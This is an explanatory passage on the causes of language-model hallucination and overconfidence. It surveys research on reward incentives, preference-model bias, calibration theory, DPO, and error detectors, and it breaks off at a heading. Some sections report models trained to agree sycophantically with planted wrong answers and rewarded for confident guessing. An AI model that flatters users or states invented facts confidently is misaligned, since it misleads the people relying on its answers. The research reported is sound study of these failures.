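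Under the same rewards, a model that is right with probability p can expect 5p − 3 points from answering. If abstaining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score only when p exceeds 60%. If abstaining scores −3, the same as a wrong answer, answering is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. Most public tests create the same incentive by giving zero points for both wrong answers and abstentions.

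Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses that a model produces. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the models in these experiments to abstain, by choosing E half the time on MMLU and responding "I don't know" 40% of the time on TriviaQA. Without that preparation, a model might never try abstaining, and the better reward for it would then have no effect.

### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar answers

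A preference model is usually a fine-tuned language model itself, so it can also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Kang and colleagues studied a simplified version of this problem, training reward models on answers labelled correct (1) or incorrect (0) instead of on human comparisons. For familiar questions, the training data contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. For unfamiliar questions, one reward model was trained only on correct answers and another only on incorrect ones. On new answers to unfamiliar questions, the first model's scores moved toward 1 and the second's toward 0, whether the answers were right or wrong.

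A reward model does more harm by overrating an answer than by underrating it. If it scores an invented detail as true, reinforcement learning teaches the language model to invent more details. Scoring a true detail as false makes the language model less informative but no less truthful.

A reward model can easily overrate texts when its training examples come from a more knowledgeable model. Kang and colleagues trained what they call a standard reward model from Llama 2 7B, using short biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5. An automatic checker, FActScore, split each text into claims and checked them. A text earned 2 points for each true claim and lost 3 for each false one. Some of GPT-3.5's true claims were about things Llama 2 7B had no knowledge of. A reward model can learn from such examples that details it cannot verify often deserve a high score. The standard reward model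 vastly overestimated the reward for new texts about unfamiliar subjects.

The alternative, the conservative reward model, differs only in where its training examples come from. Llama 2 7B wrote them itself, after some supervised fine-tuning on the task. When it writes about something it doesn't know, most of the details are wrong, so the unfamiliar examples mostly have low scores. A reward model trained on them learns to give unfamiliar material a low score, and in the tests it did not overestimate scores.

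The team then trained language models to write the biographies and plot summaries, with these average shares of true facts:

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

At every level of unfamiliarity, the model in the last row produced at least as many true facts as the supervised model and far fewer false ones, so it did not reduce errors simply by writing less. For example, when asked about the puppet programme *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model mentioned only a series of short films with puppets.

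Kang and colleagues used FActScore both to supply the training scores and to grade the final results, so its errors may have inflated the gains. The developer must also collect and label new examples for each new base model. The experiments leave out human comparisons. A preference model that can't distinguish correct from incorrect claims on an unfamiliar topic would have to score them by features it can detect, such as length or a confident tone. This would probably lead to similar problems, but Kang and colleagues did not test it.

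Their account suggests a risk in fine-tuning on answers that other models wrote, as the *Rufus-Air* recipe does. If those answers contain details that the base model doesn't know, the training may teach it to supply similar details even when it has no basis for them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that learning unfamiliar facts during fine-tuning can also damage the model's knowledge of facts it had already learned.

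### Do larger models still invent answers?

Current models are far larger than Llama 2 7B and have had much more post-training. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with 270 coding prompts, some of which mention software packages that do not exist. These look like ordinary requests, but no training data could contain the knowledge they call for. The models fabricated answers to 94% of the prompts about nonexistent packages from npm, the main library of JavaScript code, 63% of those about Python modules and 33% of those about Java interfaces. The rates for the largest models were lower, at 87%, 50% and 15%.

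Larger models evidently do better, though only slightly for npm packages. There were only twelve npm prompts, so the percentages are rough, but ten of them misled at least 16 of the 17 models. These results do not test the blind-guess account, because nobody varied the models' fine-tuning data. A request to use a package also implies that the package exists, so the models may partly be deferring to the user.

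### Why true training data still produce false statements

Kang and colleagues assume that the base model lacks some facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) look at an earlier stage, pretraining, and argue that it would lead a base model to produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true.

Their proof compares generating statements with judging them. They define a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half of the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors, drawn evenly from all plausible errors. Any base model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Let err_iiv be the share of items it misjudges and err the probability that it generates an error. Then

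err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

The judge can err by accepting a false statement or rejecting a true one. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will generate it at least that often. If it rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement very little probability. The probability these truths lose must go to other statements. The accepted statements can't take up much of it if δ is small, and the rejected truths can't hold much if there are far fewer truths than errors, so most of it goes to false statements. The factor of 2 appears because true and false items each make up half of the test.

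Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss, so training would correct the error. Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of calibration, but it covers only one threshold and is much weaker than the ECE.

When a model is asked for someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". In the version of the bound that includes prompts, the middle term, |V|/|E|, is then 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the model misjudges 10% of birthday statements and δ is zero, it must generate a wrong birthday at least 20% − 0.5% = 19.5% of the time. The bound is useful only if wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. On a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the bound is uninformative, so Kalai and colleagues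 use a separate theorem for questions with few options.

### Facts that appear only once

How often the judge fails depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples and apply it to a new word, but knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help it work out another. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, draws the same contrast between recurring patterns, such as grammar, and one-off details, on which some errors are unavoidable.

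For facts without a pattern, the share that appear only once in a text indicates how many are missing from it, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthday appears exactly once, about 20% of further statements from the same sources would be about people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. If a model names a date for one of those people, it has one chance in 365 of being right.

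The errors come from facts the model never saw. The facts it saw once only help to estimate how many unseen facts there are, and the model may well have memorised them.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. With N training examples, their bound is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

with a probability of at least 99%, where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The paper's short version is that a singleton rate of 20% leads to errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. That holds only for very large N. With δ at zero and a million birthday statements, the third term, an allowance for chance, takes away 11.8 percentage points, and the guaranteed error rate is 7.7%. With a hundred million statements, the allowance drops to 1.5 points and the guarantee rises to 18%.

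Kalai and Vempala had already shown in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a much higher guarantee is impossible under these assumptions. The paper introduced the argument in a form without prompts or abstentions. It describes an algorithm that memorises its training facts and mixes in random unseen ones at the right rate. This algorithm stays calibrated and makes errors at about the rate the estimate predicts.

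A singleton rate of 20% is a reason to expect a substantial number of invented birthdays, but it does not predict the error rate of any particular assistant. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the strength of the relation between single occurrences, calibration and hallucination varied considerably with model type, model size and data, so the paper relies only on the direction of the relation.

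The bound also permits a system that never hallucinates. Such a system could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise respond "I don't know". Its δ is large because it does not try to match the training text. A base model that does match its training text abstains only as often as the text does. Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain wherever it lacks knowledge, as in Kang's TriviaQA experiment, but this requires some internal sign that the knowledge is missing.

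### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a sign in small open models. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then analysed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents them as a combination of a few "features" drawn from many thousands, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept.

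Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One known-name feature responds to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and one unknown-name feature responds to the invented title "Turquoise Submarine". The clearest features were in the middle layers. The researchers also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles and the known-name features less often, as expected if the features track what the model has learned.

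Ferrando and colleagues changed the features directly to test whether they influence behaviour. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature from the weights made the model decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

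Part of the mechanism involves attention, the operation by which a model draws information from earlier words. Certain components normally move facts from a name to the point where the answer begins. When the unknown-name feature is strong, these components draw less from the name.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features using the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Pretraining had apparently taught the model to recognise names, and post-training had connected that recognition to refusing. This would also explain why the "I don't know" labels in Kang's experiment had to match gaps in the base model's knowledge. If the labels fall on unknown names, fine-tuning can attach them to an existing signal.

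Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that summarises the finding, the model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress that response. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined because it had no record of such a person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport. The answer was of the type the question called for, much as the blind-guess account would predict.

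The mechanism can also misfire without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known names, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. Recognising a name does not guarantee that the model has the fact in question. A question about an obscure bakery in Paris might therefore be more likely to produce an invented answer than one about a bakery in an unknown village, because the model recognises Paris.

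The features also don't check whether a stored fact is correct. In the forum post's small experiment, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and the known-name features still worked on this wrong answer. The explanation is incomplete in other ways. The Anthropic team often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to change an answer, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline a question about Michael Jordan.

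### Distribution shift as one cause among several

Kalai and colleagues list several sources of error besides arbitrary facts. Training text contains falsehoods, which base models repeat. Some problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, are too hard for any practical computation. A model may also be badly suited to a task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Its input splits the word into chunks such as "EEP", so most of the letters do not appear separately. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

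They also list distribution shift. Their example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", an unusual question that may lead some models to a wrong answer. They suggest that shift may also contribute to the counting errors, but they think an unsuitable model is more likely the main cause, since a reasoning model counts correctly.

The main theorem of Kalai and colleagues shows that models make errors even when training and test questions come from the same distribution. They expect more errors under distribution shift, when the two differ. For example, a larger share of questions about obscure people would raise the rate of invented answers in the same way that tax questions lowered the help service's accuracy.

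Some of the disagreement about shift comes from the way people use the term. Kang and colleagues describe unfamiliar questions as a shift relative to the pretraining data, even when they come from the same source as the fine-tuning questions. If every missing fact counts as a shift, then every invented fact involves one by definition. It is more useful to reserve the term for a difference between the training and test distributions, as in the theorem, because shift and missing knowledge can then occur separately:

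| | No hallucination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| **No shift** | Asked for Einstein's birthday in ordinary words, the model gives the date it has seen many times. | Asked in the same words for the birthday of someone missing from its training text, it invents a date. |
| **Shift** | Asked for the capital of France in misspelled English, with the answer in pirate style, it names Paris. | Asked for the mayor after an election it has no information about, it gives the previous mayor's name as current. |

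A model can hallucinate without a shift, as it did with the invented birthday. Neither a shift, as in the pirate question, nor missing knowledge guarantees a hallucination. Kang and colleagues' reinforcement-trained models shared a base model and were given the same unfamiliar questions, but they guessed when abstaining scored −3 and abstained when it scored 0.

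## How preference training distorts confidence

A model that guesses "1931" for the village bakery does less harm if its confidence in that year is low. Researchers measure confidence in three main ways: they check the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer, sample fifty answers and count how many name 1931, or ask the model to write a score such as "9 out of 10". Training can change one of these measures and barely affect another, which explains some of the disagreement between studies.

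### From a small reward gap to near-certainty

The rule that a reward gap of Δ multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(Δ/β) follows from the training objective. For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x)·r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x)·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where both sums run over all possible answers y. To find the maximum, define the distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

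Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x). When this expression replaces r in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is largest when π equals π*.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to answer the bakery question with "It opened in 1931" or "Possibly the 1930s, but I have no record of it". The preference model scores the confident answer one point higher, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means labellers would choose it only 73% of the time. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of the confident answer by exp(1/0.25) = e⁴, or about 55, so the trained model gives it 98% of the time.

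If the preference model adds that point whether the answer is right or wrong, confident wording loses most of its value as a sign that the answer is right. For example, if the starting model words 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong answers confidently, multiplying the odds of confident wording by 55 raises these shares to 99.5% and 93%. Confident wording goes from being four times as common in right answers as in wrong ones to only 1.07 times as common.

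Training can also concentrate probability on one guess. If the starting model gives each of four years a 25% chance and the preference model happens to score them 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the last year's probability rises to 84%, although training has given the model no new information about the bakery. Real training may stop well short of the exact optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of these shifts better than their size.

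### Preference models favour confident answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether preference models score confident answers higher. They took chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a public test set for preference models, and added a line to each with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, the preference models consistently gave more reward to the copy with high confidence, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. When the chosen answer stated low confidence and the rejected one stated high confidence, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than they had without the added lines.

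Leng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language models. They asked four released models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The two models without preference training used a wide range of scores, while their preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near the top. A biased preference model would produce this change, but comparing released models can't prove that the bias caused it.

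Ordinary preference data rarely include answers with a written confidence score, so the preference models were scoring text of a kind they had hardly seen. The first of two corrections, called PPO-M, supplies the missing examples. (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm typically used for RLHF.) It makes four versions of each comparison, pairing the chosen and the rejected answer with a high and a low score, and trains the preference model further to minimise

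−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

The preference model learns to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the preference model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer as r̂, and sets the final reward to

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

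where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and r̄ is a running average of recent rewards. If the average is 1.0, an answer worth 1.5 earns 1.9 when the model states a confidence of 0.9 and 1.1 when it states 0.1. An answer worth 0.5 earns 0.1 with high confidence and 0.9 with low confidence.

In tests with Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on six datasets, both corrections produced lower calibration error than ordinary PPO, with similar or better accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M lowered Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Neither method checks whether an answer is true, so a fluent false answer that the preference model scores well still gets a higher reward when the language model sounds sure of it. Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model addresses a different fault, overrating unfamiliar claims.

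### The Alignment Paradox study

In a September 2026 preprint, *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues measured the probabilities that models assign to their answers. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which covers many obscure people, places and works, and 9,758 came from TriviaQA. Each model generated its answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, and a program checked the answer against a list of accepted names.

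Confidence here is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90 has a confidence of 0.96, although the probability of the whole answer is 0.88. A "confident error" is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
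|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

The number of confident errors, such as naming Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*, rose by a factor of 10 to 35, partly because post-trained models give more confident answers overall, including correct ones. The share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from the published counts, rose by a factor of three to ten. This share is more useful to someone who relies on a 95% threshold. The base models' confident answers were wrong about as often as the threshold suggests, while the post-trained models' were wrong up to a quarter of the time. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident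 errors and confirmed 98.6% as false.

Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, those whose Wikipedia pages get 10 to 10,000 views a month. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question with some randomness, the models repeated the same false name in 68.4% of cases. This weakens any detector based on disagreement between samples, such as semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 on base models and 0.51, barely better than chance, on post-trained ones. These two values appear only in the preprint's text, without a breakdown by model or dataset. Even when the prompt included a passage or record containing the right answer, Mistral-7B still missed about three in ten of the questions it had confidently answered wrong.

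The chat format might have caused the overconfidence, since only the post-trained models received it. As a control, Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models a bare prompt with just the question. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model. After post-training, it made 1,630 with the chat format and 864 with the bare prompt. The corresponding counts were 18, 637 and 108 for Llama-3-8B, and 92, 924 and 378 for Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changed weights. But the bare prompt removed about half of the excess errors for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama, so the format evidently matters a great deal. The control was also imperfect, because the base models' prompt included two solved examples and an instruction to answer with only a name, and the bare prompt had neither.

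A second comparison follows Tülu 3, an openly documented version of Llama-3.1-8B, through its training stages. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length can't explain the increase. Preference training, here the DPO stage, is only one of the causes, because the count also rose in the other two stages.

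The researchers converted each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token to find where the confidence arises in the network. In Mistral-7B, the two leading tokens had nearly equal scores through the first 85% of the layers. The gap then widened to more than four points, making the leading token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. The gap developed in almost the same way for confident right answers and confident wrong ones, so it cannot be used to detect errors early.

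Several of the preprint's numbers conflict. Post-training lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points in every pair in the main results but raises it in the breakdown by dataset. The Mistral base model answers 52.3% of questions correctly overall in the main results, but the breakdown gives 28.5% for one dataset and 45.1% for the other, which cannot average to 52.3%. Qwen3-14B makes 2,061 confident errors in one place and 1,130 in another. The introduction gives the excess under the bare prompt as 4.1 to 6.0 times the base level, but the control reaches 13.7 times. Differences in prompts may explain some of these conflicts. Confident errors increase roughly tenfold or more with the chat format in both sets of results, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The tested models have 7 to 14 billion parameters and gave short factual answers, so the leading models of 2026 may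 behave differently.

### Over-optimisation and a cap on the margin

The risk of over-optimisation grows as training changes the language model. Its answers become less like those the labellers compared, so the preference model must extrapolate to score them, and its scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. The KL penalty is meant to limit this risk.

The exponential factor in the solution amplifies the effect of rare scoring mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers is a fluent fabrication that the preference model overrates by three points, and all other answers have the same reward. At the optimum, the model gives these fabrications 2% of the time with β = 1 and 99% of the time with β = 0.25.

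DPO can also make a model overconfident. Its loss for one comparison is −log σ(m), where m is β times the change in the log odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one since training began. The slope of this loss, −σ(−m), shrinks in magnitude from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.018 at m = 4 but never reaches zero, so training can always lower the loss by making m larger. Huang and colleagues argue that training keeps increasing m even when the model has no information favouring either answer, and that its confidence therefore grows without limit.

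The argument holds only if each pair has a single verdict. If 100 labellers judged the same pair and 73 chose the first answer, the loss would be lowest at a margin of about 1, and training would not push the margin higher. Preference datasets usually record one verdict per pair, so the concern is realistic. But the argument covers only the pairs in the training data, and experiments are needed to show whether the confidence spreads to false answers on other questions.

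Huang and colleagues ran DPO on the post-trained Mistral-7B with 3,000 comparisons, repeating the same data up to ten times. The model's confident errors rose from 1,615 before DPO to 1,630 after one pass and 2,409 after eight, while its accuracy dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%. In separate single-pass runs, a smaller β produced more confident errors (1,701 with β = 0.05, compared with 1,595 with β = 0.2), as the formula for the optimum predicts.

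Their remedy replaces m in the loss with the smaller of m and a cap,

M_max = M_0·exp(−γH/ln|V|).

H is the entropy of the starting model's first token, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely, and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The main experiments use M_0 = 3.8 and γ = 1. Once a pair reaches the cap, the slope is zero and the pair no longer affects the weights. The cap is meant to be lower where the model is less certain, but it hardly varies. At an entropy of 0.9, about the average for this model on the test questions, it falls only from 3.8 to 3.5. In a test on 2,000 questions, the model made 153 confident errors with ordinary DPO, 142 with a fixed cap and 138 with a varying cap.

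After eight passes, the model trained with the cap made 1,559 confident errors, 35.3% fewer than with ordinary DPO, and kept its accuracy of 47.6%. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. The cap prevented most of the extra confident errors caused by repeated training, but its lowest count, 1,480 after ten passes, was only 8% below the count before this round of DPO began.

### Why base models can be calibrated

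In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why base models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them to report their confidence. They sample 50 answers to each question, group those that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris in some form, the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy.

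Their argument resembles Kalai and colleagues' reason for expecting a small δ, which is that pretraining should correct any error that a simple rescaling of probabilities would remove. Suppose a model assigns its top answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we group all other answers together, its average loss is −0.6·log 0.7 − 0.4·log 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673.

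Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no adjustment that raises or lowers the probability of its most likely answer according to the model's confidence would reduce its loss. They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds all the easily learned adjustments of this kind. An adjustment also has to start with the first token, so the model needs information about its likely answer before it starts writing. DPO and reinforcement learning minimise different losses, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from them, though it does not rule it out.

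The team ran more than 650 evaluations on four model families, with sizes from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, hard facts, and school and competition mathematics. Base and post-trained models both received five solved examples in every prompt, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in *The Alignment Paradox*. Nearly all base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

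In one family based on Mistral-7B, the supervised fine-tuned version remained much better calibrated than the DPO version. This seems to contradict the Tülu 3 results, where supervised fine-tuning alone quadrupled the confident errors, but the two studies used different measures and different training data. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among samples over the whole range of confidence, while Huang and colleagues counted errors in single answers with very high token probabilities. On a similar Mistral family, Huang and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning changed the number of confident errors little, from 1,341 to 1,473, once they lowered their threshold to 0.80 to allow for the fine-tuned model's longer answers.

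Reasoning before answering made base models underconfident on mathematics. On the school problems, a model's most common final answer was nearly always right, but often only a modest share of its 50 solutions reached it. If 25 of them agree on the correct answer, the model's confidence is only 50% on a question it gets right. The theory implies poor calibration here because a model usually can't predict its answer before working through the problem. The researchers also tested the theory by training small LoRA add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers directly from the question. Models for which this was easy were also better calibrated. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition problems.

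The theory covers only questions similar to those in the training data. A base model whose training text ends before an election may name the previous mayor in 49 of 50 samples. Its confidence in the outdated answer is then 98%, and nothing in its training could have corrected this.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

When a program checks each answer against the truth, the training signal no longer favours confident wording over accuracy. The model can still become overconfident, because rewarding correct answers favours committing to one answer. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three answers, and these match their chances of being right. If it samples answers in those proportions, it is right 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 40% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore removes the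 variation between samples that showed the model's uncertainty.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change in Qwen3-8B after training on mathematics with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above their average. On problems from the AIME 2024 competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance shrank from 0.006 to about 0.001, so nearly every answer received the same high score. The overconfidence error, which is the ECE counted only over groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The confidence was probably a score that the model wrote out, because another measure defined in the paper, the product of all token probabilities, would be close to zero for a long solution.

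Ma and colleagues argue that a reward for accuracy alone pushes a model to put all its probability on a single solution. The objective doesn't require this, since any mixture of correct solutions earns the full reward. They also argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict when a model is overconfident. If confidence tends to be higher on right answers, changing the weights to raise accuracy tends to raise confidence too, while calibration requires lowering it. Their calculation treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target, although raising accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. Still, two earlier methods that combined the goals improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Ma and colleagues avoid this by giving a separate reward to the tokens that state the model's confidence.

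### Training a model to agree

User feedback made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Whether sycophancy training also damages calibration was tested in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, but the experiment did not show that it does. Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to accept wrong answers planted in the prompt. Agreeing earned 1 point, contradicting lost 1, hedging earned 0.2, and expressing certainty earned up to 0.5 more. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

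The measure of confidence may have missed an effect. Sahoo used the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D before it wrote anything, but the reward was based on the text it wrote. A model could learn to sound certain without much change in these probabilities. The training was also short, and before it began the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts. Refitting the letter probabilities on 200 questions reduced the expected calibration error to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.060 for the untrained one. This suggests that the miscalibration was repairable, at least for new questions from the same test.

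### Learning from their own false statements

Post-training can also add false content. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied models that reason at length before answering. If the final answer is correct, the usual form of reinforcement learning rewards the whole text, including any false statements along the way. In the paper's example, a model asked about a mountain first places Mount Everest in Arizona, then retracts this and answers correctly. The training update makes both the correct answer and the retracted statement more likely.

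The researchers trained six open models on two sets of knowledge questions. GPT-4.1-mini picked false statements out of reasoning that had led to correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one option. After the update, the models chose the false option an average of 4.83 percentage points more often than before. For false statements the models made on questions left out of training, the increase was 0.17 points, so a general sharpening of the models' probabilities can't explain the difference.

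The models memorised falsehoods about equally whether or not they had been retracted. The effect was strongest on the questions the models found hardest, and this matters because 25% to 55% of the sentences in their reasoning contained a false fact. The models also became less likely to abstain on the rewarded falsehoods, by 7.23% on average.

These figures measure recall rather than confidence, and a model that picks a false option from a list will not necessarily state it in conversation. But the probability that the model would answer the original question with the false statement also rose sharply after the update and stayed higher. Most of the training ran without a KL penalty, as in the 2026 recipes that Lambert lists. Such memorisation could help explain why post-trained models repeat the same false answer across samples, though Atmakuru and Goyal did not test that link.

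## Detecting errors from outputs and internal activations

A post-trained model may give the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question, so consistency does not guarantee that an answer is correct. Researchers have built many detectors that score how doubtful an answer is, and the choice among them depends partly on how much access someone has to the model. Token probabilities are available from a single answer if the company serving the model discloses them. Semantic entropy requires several answers to the same question but can be estimated from their text alone. Activation probes and input-novelty detectors require the network's internal activations, which usually only the people running the model can read.

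### Token probability

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product:

p(y|x) = p(y_1|x) · p(y_2|x, y_1) · … · p(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_(T−1)),

where T is the number of tokens. A detector can flag answers for which this product is low. It adds almost no computation, because the model works out each factor anyway in order to write the answer.

The product is the probability of one exact wording, though, and most answers can be worded in several ways. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". Suppose a model names Paris in 90% of its answers to a question, but words them as "Paris" (40%), "It's Paris" (30%) or "The capital is Paris" (20%). The most probable wording gets only 40%. If the same model answers the bakery question with a bare "1931" 45% of the time, that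 guess looks more reliable than the answer it knows.

Multiplying token probabilities also gives longer answers lower scores. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer scores 0.86 and a thirty-token answer scores 0.21. The geometric mean, which *The Alignment Paradox* used, is 0.95 for both, but an average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If 29 tokens in a thirty-token sentence about the bakery have a probability of 0.99 and the year has only 0.20, the geometric mean is still 0.94.

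One refinement, claim-conditioned probability, uses a second model to discount alternative tokens that would leave the meaning of the claim unchanged. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 signals on four tasks and found it among the most consistent. The plain product of token probabilities did about as well on average, but its rank varied more between tasks. They tested three small models from 2023, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

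### Semantic entropy

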